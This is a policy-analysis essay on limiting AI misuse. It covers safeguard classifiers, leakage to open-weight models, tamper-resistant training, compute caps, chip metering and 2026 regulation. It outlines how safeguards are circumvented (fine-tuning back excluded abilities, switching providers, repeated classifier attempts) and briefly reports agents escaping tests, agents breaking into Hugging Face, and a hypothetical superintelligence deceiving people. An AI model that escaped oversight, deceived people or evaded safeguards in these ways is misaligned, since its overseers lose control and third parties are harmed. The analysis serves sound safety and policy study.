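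Even a low rate of false alarms makes it hard to pick out dangerous people. Suppose a billion people each ask one harmless question a week, and a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 of those questions. It would flag 500,000 innocent people every week. If it also caught all 1,000 of the dangerous users in the earlier illustration, only about one flagged person in 500 would be dangerous. A provider that banned people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent people, so it needs repeated signs or a closer look at each case before banning anyone.

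### Three ways to lose the protection

These measurements apply only to harms that somebody listed, on one provider's system, for as long as that provider keeps the safeguard. The classifiers in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues cover only the four classes of weapon, so their success doesn't show whether the same assistant would help someone plan a coup. A provider can also weaken its safeguards whenever they cost too much or annoy too many customers. Cunningham and colleagues report that costs and refusals limited the practical use of the first generation of classifiers. A provider has much less reason to drop classifiers that make up only 1 per cent of its computing costs.

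A patch fails when a request falls outside what its designers foresaw. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert. If outstanding scientists can miss a danger in a device they built, the people who write lists of forbidden subjects will miss some dangers too. A superintelligent assistant would make this worse, since it could discover dangers no human has thought of.

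Some harmful projects also consist of parts that look harmless. Nielsen points out that several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse. In politics, someone who wants to seize power needs speeches, budgets, staff rotas and legal advice, and so does someone who wants to win an election. A classifier that blocked all such requests would make the assistant useless to honest politicians. Monitoring a whole account may reveal more of the plan, but the provider still sees only what the customer does on its own service.

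The protection can also disappear if someone alters the model. Evo 2, an AI model for biology from the Arc Institute, was trained on about 128,000 genomes, but its developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. Nielsen reports that the exclusion worked, in that the model treats real human viruses as biologically implausible and does very badly when asked to generate them. But the developers published the model and its training code, so anyone with suitable data can train it further. The developers warned that this might circumvent the exclusion.

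Nielsen is nearly certain that someone could quickly and easily restore the missing ability. He offers no test of this for Evo 2, but he gives a good reason why people would want to try. Gene therapies use viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system, so legitimate companies need a model that works well on such viruses. He also cites a 2023 study in which Anjali Gopal and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available language model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

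Leaving out data may become less effective as models improve. Evo 2 knows little about human viruses because it learned mainly by example. A superintelligent assistant could learn quickly and reason from general biology, so it might work out much of what its developers had omitted. To prevent this, they would have to omit much more, which would make the assistant less useful to medicine.

Finally, a user can switch to a less guarded system, which requires no skill at altering models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly got in the way of its tests of two other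 open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Less guarded models may also be cheaper. AISI puts the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 for two Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but these prices are not for equal work, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models.

### Truth as a fixed target and safety as a negotiated one

Nielsen believes these failures have a common cause. Developers who want a model to understand the world as deeply as possible have a clear goal, because they can check the model against reality. Making a model "safe" requires deciding which truths it should withhold, and people disagree about that. Nielsen expects national militaries, many open-source groups and people who value truth for its own sake to draw the line in different places from the companies that make today's consumer products. These groups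 can also reuse much of the work that went into the guarded models. He concludes that unrestricted systems are inherently far easier to build, and that guardrails are therefore unstable.

He compares guarding an AI model with trying to make matches safe. Someone might manage it for one kind of match, but fire would be as dangerous as before. Real safety matches support the comparison. They prevent accidents because they light only on a special surface, but an arsonist can still strike one on the box.

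Nielsen is right that "safe" has no fixed meaning. The three Claude models differed greatly in how many harmless sequences they declined to assess, even though they came from the same company. Nielsen notes that Elon Musk's Grok uses safety methods similar to its rivals' but with different settings, perhaps because Musk wants a different kind of customer.

But a negotiated limit can last a long time. Governments negotiated the list of Schedule 1 chemicals, and nearly all of them accept it. Very few customers would leave a provider because its assistant refused to help them make nerve gas. A narrow rule about weapons of mass destruction could therefore last much longer than a broad rule about dangerous knowledge, which honest researchers would constantly run into.

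Another problem with the argument is that training a leading model is extremely expensive, however clear the goal. If safeguards add about 1 per cent to running costs, a company that already has such a model saves little by removing them, and a person who wants an unrestricted one usually can't afford to build it. Whether the safeguards last depends mainly on how many organisations can build a model of that strength, and on whether any of them publishes it. They might last for years if only three companies could build one and all kept the same narrow weapons rule, but if thirty could, dangerous users would only need to find the least careful company.

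Nielsen's conclusion could still be correct, because the number of capable organisations may well grow and some already publish their models. In a postscript to his essay, he suggests that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Law and democracy developed and helped to contain that power, but he thinks it would be foolish to count on institutions improving fast enough this time.

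If the guardrails did hold, whoever negotiated the meaning of "safe" would have considerable power. The Interfluidity blog post *Alignment is confinement* replies to Nielsen by imagining a superintelligence that successfully promotes human welfare. Because people misuse discoveries, such a system might hide them, and might even deceive people to keep them from making the discoveries themselves. It would manage humans for their own good instead of increasing what they can do.

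Today, a provider decides which subjects are forbidden and can read what its customers write, but its power is limited because customers who object can go elsewhere. Dangerous users can also get around the safeguards by switching providers, so a provider can't make its patches inescapable without gaining much more control over its customers.

### What a small leak does

Suppose all 1,000 dangerous users in the earlier illustration use guarded assistants, and the safeguards stop 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Each user's yearly chance of success falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, and the fifty-year risk falls from over 99 per cent to about 5 per cent.

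Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous users have an equally capable assistant without safeguards. The expected number of successes over fifty years is then

900 × 0.000001 × 50 + 100 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.045 + 0.5 = 0.545

and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.545), or about 42 per cent. The 100 unguarded users account for over nine-tenths of the expected successes. The same calculation for other shares gives these fifty-year risks:

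| Share of dangerous users with an unguarded equivalent | If safeguards stop 99% of attempts | If safeguards stop every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 42% | 39% |
| 50% | 92% | 92% |
| All | 99% | 99% |

When a tenth of the dangerous users have an alternative, perfect safeguards would reduce the risk only from 42 to 39 per cent. Once safeguards are fairly good, closing off the alternatives is much more useful than improving the safeguards further.

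The leak can matter even more to someone who doubts that the world is vulnerable. In the earlier variation, with only a 10 per cent chance that an easy way to cause devastation existed, the fifty-year risk was about 10 per cent. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts would cut that risk to about 4 per cent. If a tenth of the dangerous users had an equivalent assistant without safeguards, the risk would return to about 10 per cent, because in a vulnerable world those 100 people would almost certainly be enough to cause devastation.

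All of this depends on invented numbers, and nobody knows what share of dangerous users would switch assistants. The share is probably larger than among the public, since ordinary customers have little reason to leave an assistant that helps with nearly everything they ask. But some dangerous people are disorganised and would give up after a refusal.

### How long a patch lasts

A dangerous user needs only a model good enough for the attack. If closed models reach that level first, their safeguards delay the danger only until an unguarded model reaches it too, because a determined user can then switch. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that delay lasts.

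Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index Epoch AI used, which combines many tests. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used few simulated networks.

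It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, gives a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. In October 2026 it put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. These figures don't show open models steadily catching up, but the tests and methods behind them differ too much to show that the lag is growing either.

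Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public tests suggest, because developers can see those tests and may tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It warns, however, that poor service from the companies hosting the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models.

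The estimates suggest that open models will gain a dangerous ability within about four months to a year of closed models gaining it. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. AISI's study also didn't cover biology, where the lag may differ from the lag in hacking.

Even if an open-weight model needs expensive hardware when it first matches a closed one, that is a weak obstacle to using it. Companies rent out access to open-weight models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year.

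The delay could be much longer if developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or zero if a closed rival had equally strong models and weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain models for hacking risks reportedly excludes open-source ones. Rules that bind every provider could close such gaps, but they would go beyond patching individual assistants.

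Publishing models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company may be able to use a new model the day it comes out, while most of the organisations the model could protect have no staff to set it up.

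### What the delay is for

A safeguard that lasts seven months is still better than none, and several imperfect safeguards can be much stronger together than any one alone. Two layers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts will together stop 99 per cent if they fail independently, but fewer if the same trick defeats both. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier detected different signs of harm, which is some evidence that layers can fail in different ways.

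Account bans add more than these figures suggest, because they limit how often someone can try. Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success. Someone who made fifty attempts would have about an 89 per cent chance of getting through at least once, but someone banned after three would have only about a 13 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned person may open another account, so these numbers only illustrate why a provider should want both classifiers and bans. Bans can't protect open-weight models, because nobody can ban the person who runs one.

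The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. In the illustration, suppose guarded assistants hold the yearly hazard to a hundredth of its former level for seven months, after which every dangerous user gets an unguarded equivalent and nothing else has changed. The fifty-year risk is still 99 per cent, because the hazard returns to its former level for the remaining 49 years.

Now suppose that, by the end of the seven months, other measures have permanently made attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed. The fifty-year risk is then about 5 per cent with the patch and 10 per cent without it, because the patch reduces the risk while those measures are being prepared. If the same measures took five years to put in place, the patch would lower the fifty-year risk only from 42 per cent to 39.

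AISI says the lag gives defenders who already have access to the strongest closed models time to prepare. They can use those models to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Some companies give selected defenders the full abilities of a new model first. But a fix protects people only once it reaches their computers, and publishing it before then can give attackers a head start. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

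A patch on an assistant that holds for a few months may leave enough time to fix a browser and distribute the update, but far too little to change the ventilation in a country's buildings or negotiate a treaty. Work on these slower protections has to begin before any model has the dangerous ability, because a patch will probably fail before the work is finished.

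## Constraints that bind every developer and every copy

Patches fail to stop some dangerous users, mainly because those users can get an equally good assistant without safeguards. Systematic constraints are meant to remove that alternative. To do so, a limit must cover every provider and apply to copies and altered versions as well as the original. Someone other than the provider must also enforce it, because a limit that a provider can relax for its own customers is only a patch.

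The European Union brought a limit of roughly this kind into force on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), nobody in the EU may now supply or use AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The ban applies to altered copies of a system as well as the original, but officials can't easily find a person who runs an open-weight image model at home. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission instead wrote to Google, Apple and Meta to ask how they keep such apps off their services. Pressure on a few large companies can make the apps much rarer, which is well worth doing for this harm, but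 it would be far less adequate against a weapon that one person has to build only once.

### Caps and licences on computing power

A cap on computing power limits how many calculations may go into an AI model. Developers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a worldwide cap in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he suggests initial limits of 10^27 operations to produce any output of a model, counting both training and use, and a speed of 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 a second.

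Aguirre would cap computing power because specialised chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count, whereas software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium. For systems below the caps, he would add tiered licences. The developer of a weak system would only have to notify the regulator, while the developer of a very capable one would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control before starting work.

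Developers would begin by submitting quarterly estimates and move towards cryptographic proof of the operations behind each output. Under the rule in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, the count for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Without this rule, a developer could train an enormous model, have it write the training data for a small one, and declare only the small one.

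The cap could miss dangerous models because, as Aguirre concedes, computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. Evo 2, a biology model whose developers left human viruses out of its training data, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per nucleotide, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 1/450 of the cap. A developer could train a similar model with the viruses included and stay far below the cap.

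If 99 developers obey the cap but one secretly breaks it and publishes the forbidden model, everyone can have that model. The cap therefore has to hold in nearly every country. Aguirre thinks at least China and the United States would each have to decide against building superintelligence before an agreement could work.

If the cap worked, nobody would have a superintelligent assistant. Aguirre intends this, because he believes such systems would escape human control whoever owned them. But by this report's definitions, the cap would postpone the question of whether a world full of superintelligent assistants can be stable. Licences could in principle allow such assistants under certain conditions, if somebody knew which conditions were enough.

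### How a cap wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that a capability needs C operations today and that training becomes g times as efficient every year. After t years the capability needs C / g^t operations, so the requirement falls by a factor F after

t = ln F / ln g

F is 100 for a fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations. That fall takes about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 2.6 years if it improves sixfold.

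Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3, so sixfold is slightly above the range.

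| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The fewer chips a computation needs, the harder it is for an inspector to find. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If it sustains 40 per cent of that rate, 10^26 operations would keep about 8,000 chips busy for a year. Those chips need a data centre with a large electricity supply, which is hard to hide. For 10^24 operations in a year, 80 chips are enough, and they fit in ten ordinary servers. A single chip can do 10^22 operations in under ten months. Newer chips are faster, so the real numbers would be smaller still.

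No single row of the table deserves much weight. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. A cap might slow efficiency gains by preventing the large experiments researchers use to find them. But capable assistants could speed up those gains by doing the research themselves, and if the assistants are widely available, many people could have them do it.

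A regulator could respond by lowering the cap as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^25 within 4.2 years. Every training run that developers at first only had to report would then be illegal, including those of honest companies with harmless products. If the regulator left the cap unchanged, each factor of ten by which the compute needed for a dangerous capability exceeds the cap today would delay that capability by 2.1 years, or by 1.3 years if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

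Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and better algorithms could make them irrelevant. He values them mainly for the time they would give. A hundredfold margin could hold for two and a half to eight years, whereas a patch on a closed model may last only until open models catch up, four months to a year later. If the margin held that long, it could allow substantial progress on some of the slower protections, such as better ventilation in public buildings.

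### Limits built into chips

A cap written only in law relies on honest reports. Aguirre would back it up with the chips themselves. Many phones already contain hardware that runs only approved operating systems and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. He lists several similar functions for AI chips:

| Function | What the chip does | What a regulator could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Reports where it is, and can shut down in the wrong place | Smuggling |
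| Approved connections | Links only to chips on a list | The size of a cluster |
| Metering | Stops after a set amount of work until it receives new permission | Unlicensed training or use |
| Speed limit | Runs a model no faster than a set rate | Very fast systems |
| Attested training | Produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation behind a model | False reports |

Metering is the most powerful of these. If the allowance is small, the owner needs new permission every few days, and a regulator can stop a model by withholding that permission.

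Only location checks are close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden countries, above all China. The method could be inspection, a statement from the company or a ping, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer a server, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer.

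People disagree about whether the industry can do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. Neither side is neutral, since Foster wants the bill to pass and the association doesn't. Location is the simplest function in the table, so doubts about it apply more strongly to metering.

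The bill's wording is also too loose for a strict limit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that accepts "periodic" audits as one of several alternatives. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that an owner who knows an inspection's date can move the evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors come unannounced. The same version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

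Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill, together with two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bills will probably become law.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing, or for whom. A company can rent chips in another country without moving any. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and tries to address this by requiring licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. But the rule still concerns who the customer is, and nothing in it or the bill, as these reports describe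 them, would stop a permitted customer from using a permitted chip to train a model on the genomes of human viruses.

Stronger functions built into chips would also have gaps. Chips sold before the requirement took effect would keep working without these functions. Owners would have years to tamper with their chips, and a government laboratory could attack the hardware with specialized tools. A country with its own chip factories could leave the functions out.

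Metering also gives whoever grants the permissions a new power to switch off any AI system that depends on them. They could use this power against an opposition party as easily as against someone making a pathogen. Aguirre suggests that oversight could be limited to usage data, without access to the models or their contents, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. These measures would protect secrets, but they wouldn't prevent unfair shutdowns. Preventing those would require several independent bodies to share control, or a court that could quickly overrule whoever holds it.

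### Limits built into models

If a model stayed safe however people altered it, nobody would need to monitor the chips it ran on. Ordinary safeguards fall well short of this, so in the chapter *Engineering the future* Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on what anyone may publish, like those on the details of nuclear weapons.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it safer to publish a model's weights. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by training a copy of the model on dangerous material and measuring how much of the forbidden ability comes back. After each attack, it adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while also training it to keep its ordinary abilities. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report that models trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training,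 whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a few.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. In some cases, putting the training data in a different random order was enough. A developer can prepare only for the attacks it thinks of, and it can't recall a released model when somebody thinks of another.

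Removing dangerous knowledge before training has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text without material about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a superintelligent assistant could do much more than they could with a few textbooks.

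No tamper-resistance method can make altering a model more expensive than training an equivalent one from scratch, because an attacker can always do that instead. The cost of training therefore limits the protection, and on the central estimate that cost falls by a factor of almost three each year. A cap on computing power would help keep that cost high. Tamper resistance would in turn support the cap, because a lawful model would no longer be a cheap starting point for an unlawful one.

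Applying these methods systematically would require a government to mandate them for everyone who publishes a capable model, and to have an outside body attack each model before release. A single untreated model of equal ability would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

Another proposal limits an assistant's behavior rather than its knowledge. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, at least when the stakes are high, even if their users order them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. A human accomplice may refuse an illegal order or go to the police, but an AI henchman would do neither.

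The law is a better list of forbidden acts than one company could write. Legislatures debate it in public, courts interpret it, and it already covers murder, fraud and rebellion. Agents that follow the law would also limit what officials can do. A president who orders soldiers to arrest the opposition depends on their obedience, and law-following agents would refuse an unlawful order. This design addresses the danger of someone seizing power more directly than any other design here.

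Relying on assistants to obey the law also has weaknesses. A ruler who controls the legislature can legalize the arrests first, and the agents would then carry them out. Laws differ between countries, so an assistant would need a rule for choosing among them. Harmful projects made up of lawful steps could get past this constraint, much as they get past classifiers. Obedience is also hard to check, because an inspector can test a model in a thousand made-up cases and still not know what it will do in a real one. And people who have the model's parameters can try to train the obedience away, as they can with refusals.

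### Narrow and passive assistants

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy (the ability to act without much human direction). He would leave developers fairly free to build systems that lack at least one of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is capable and general but not autonomous. He calls these systems Tool AI, and argues in *Engineering the future* that they could provide almost everything people want from more dangerous systems, though the medical benefits would come more slowly.

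The limit would work partly through the courts. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases managers could face criminal charges. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only the usual liability for negligence. A judge could also order a dangerous project to stop. Aguirre proposes starting with liability because legislators can clarify it quickly, but accepts that regulation would have to take over for the largest risks. No company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed a billion people, and there might be no court left to award them.

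Aguirre also wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers give for other dangerous machines. Ideally, the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre calls extending this to whole AI systems very ambitious, and hopes that AI will help write the proofs.

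Drexler's earlier *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) reaches similar designs by a different argument. He argues that superintelligent AI need not be a single mind with its own goals, and describes it as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a part. The collection becomes general because one of the services is developing new services. Agents are then one kind of product among many, and people can keep making the strategic decisions.

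Drexler's design mainly addresses the fear that an AI system will pursue its own aims. It does less against malicious users, and he lists the empowerment of bad actors among its risks. If the services together can do everything, a user with access to all of them has much the same help as the user of a single general assistant. But each service can be controlled separately, so a government could leave translation open to everyone and require a license for the service that designs viral proteins.

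Passivity gives weaker protection. A passive assistant leaves the user to connect the steps and notice mistakes, which lowers c for now. But a passive assistant that outperformed every expert could write the entire plan and predict the mistakes. A short program that carries out each answer and asks what to do next can also turn a system that answers questions into one that acts.

Customers want autonomous systems too, so a ban would mean withdrawing products people already pay for, such as OpenAI's personal agents. An inspector would also need to decide how much independence is too much, which is far harder than counting operations. Aguirre's caps are partly meant to avoid this problem, since they would apply even if nobody could agree on what "autonomous" means.

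### What binds developers in late 2026

No government has adopted anything as strict as these proposals. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

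Providers of very capable models must have them tested by outside experts, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from tests. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

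The Act also has a gap during development, when a cap would have to apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. A company may therefore build a model of any strength. The EU can object only when the company sells it or loses control of it, and by then thieves may have copied it.

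The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, but some states have their own laws. California and New York require developers of large advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. A bill awaiting the Illinois governor's decision in June 2026 would also require an independent auditor to check whether a company follows the policies it wrote for itself, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. In this report's terms, such laws make patches compulsory and companies more honest about them, but they don't set a common limit.

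A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, one of its sponsors proposed that states remain free to pass stricter laws. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that these duties would have expired after three years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could after three years match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4 × 10^24, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

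The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even if all six companies keep their promises, a dangerous user can go to another company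 or use a copy of a published model.

The United States and China have so far only talked. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

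A warning channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A worldwide cap would require both governments to accept limits and let outsiders verify compliance, and at the end of 2026 Trump publicly opposes the idea.

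### Inspecting factories instead of people

Enforcing a limit without exceptions seems to require inspection everywhere. If one person with a computer in a basement can break the limit, inspectors must be able to look into every basement. An authority with that right would know a great deal about everyone, and few people could refuse it anything. On this argument, a systematic constraint either fails to stop some violations or turns into authoritarian control.

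Aguirre replies that the argument is wrong for computing power. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a regulator could verify a cap with the cooperation of a handful of large firms. The cap would apply only to large clusters. Inspectors would count chips as they left the factory and track them to data centres, and would have no reason to read what people wrote to their assistants at home. Nuclear inspectors work in much the same way, tracking uranium without having to monitor physicists.

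The reply is persuasive for training the largest models. A developer would have to get the 8,000 chips in the earlier example from a supplier, and a purchase that large would be deliberate. Ordinary people would notice such a regime about as little as they notice inspections of uranium plants.

However, restricting a rival's access to chips could make the supply chain harder to inspect. The American chip rules aim to hold back one rival, China. The November rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, and China has threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, and it is unlikely to admit inspectors from the country that cut it off. The longer the present rivalry lasts, the more factories there may be to inspect. A cap that both sides accepted,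 with the same inspections for both, would give them less reason to build separate factories or refuse inspectors.

The reply also works much better for training than for use. Once a dangerous model is published, people can run copies on far fewer chips than it took to train, and before long perhaps on a single graphics card at home. Counting the chips that factories make would not show which of millions of graphics cards were running it. The cap therefore has to prevent anyone from making the dangerous model, because it can't stop people from running the model after it is published.

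Even for training, the reply weakens as efficiency improves. At the rates in the table, an inspector who starts out looking for 8,000 chips would be looking for 80 after roughly three to eight years, and for a single one after five to sixteen. A data centre is easy to find, but 80 chips fit in ten servers, which could stand in the back room of any medium-sized business, and one chip could be in a student's bedroom. At some point in those years, governments would have to choose between letting the limit lapse and searching homes and workplaces.

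## Defences outside the AI systems

Governments could avoid both letting limits lapse and searching homes by leaving the assistants with their users and making attacks fail in the outside world. Such defences lower c in the hazard formula, as patches do, but a patch lowers it only for users of one company's assistant. An air filter works whichever model the attacker uses, including an unguarded open-weight one.

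### Fire codes instead of safe matches

Nielsen compares guarded AI to safe matches, and adds that people can live with matches because they have also protected their surroundings against fire. Builders use fire-resistant materials and follow a fire code, detectors raise the alarm, and fire brigades respond. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or over $900 per resident.

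Nielsen calls work on the AI system itself "technical alignment", and work that makes the world around it safe "external alignment". Companies pay for much of the technical work because customers want assistants that do as they are told. External alignment has historically been slower, far more expensive and less profitable. Markets supply safety well when the buyer bears the harm, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. The victims of a misused assistant would mostly be third parties, whom markets protect badly, so Nielsen expects the market to provide too little protection.

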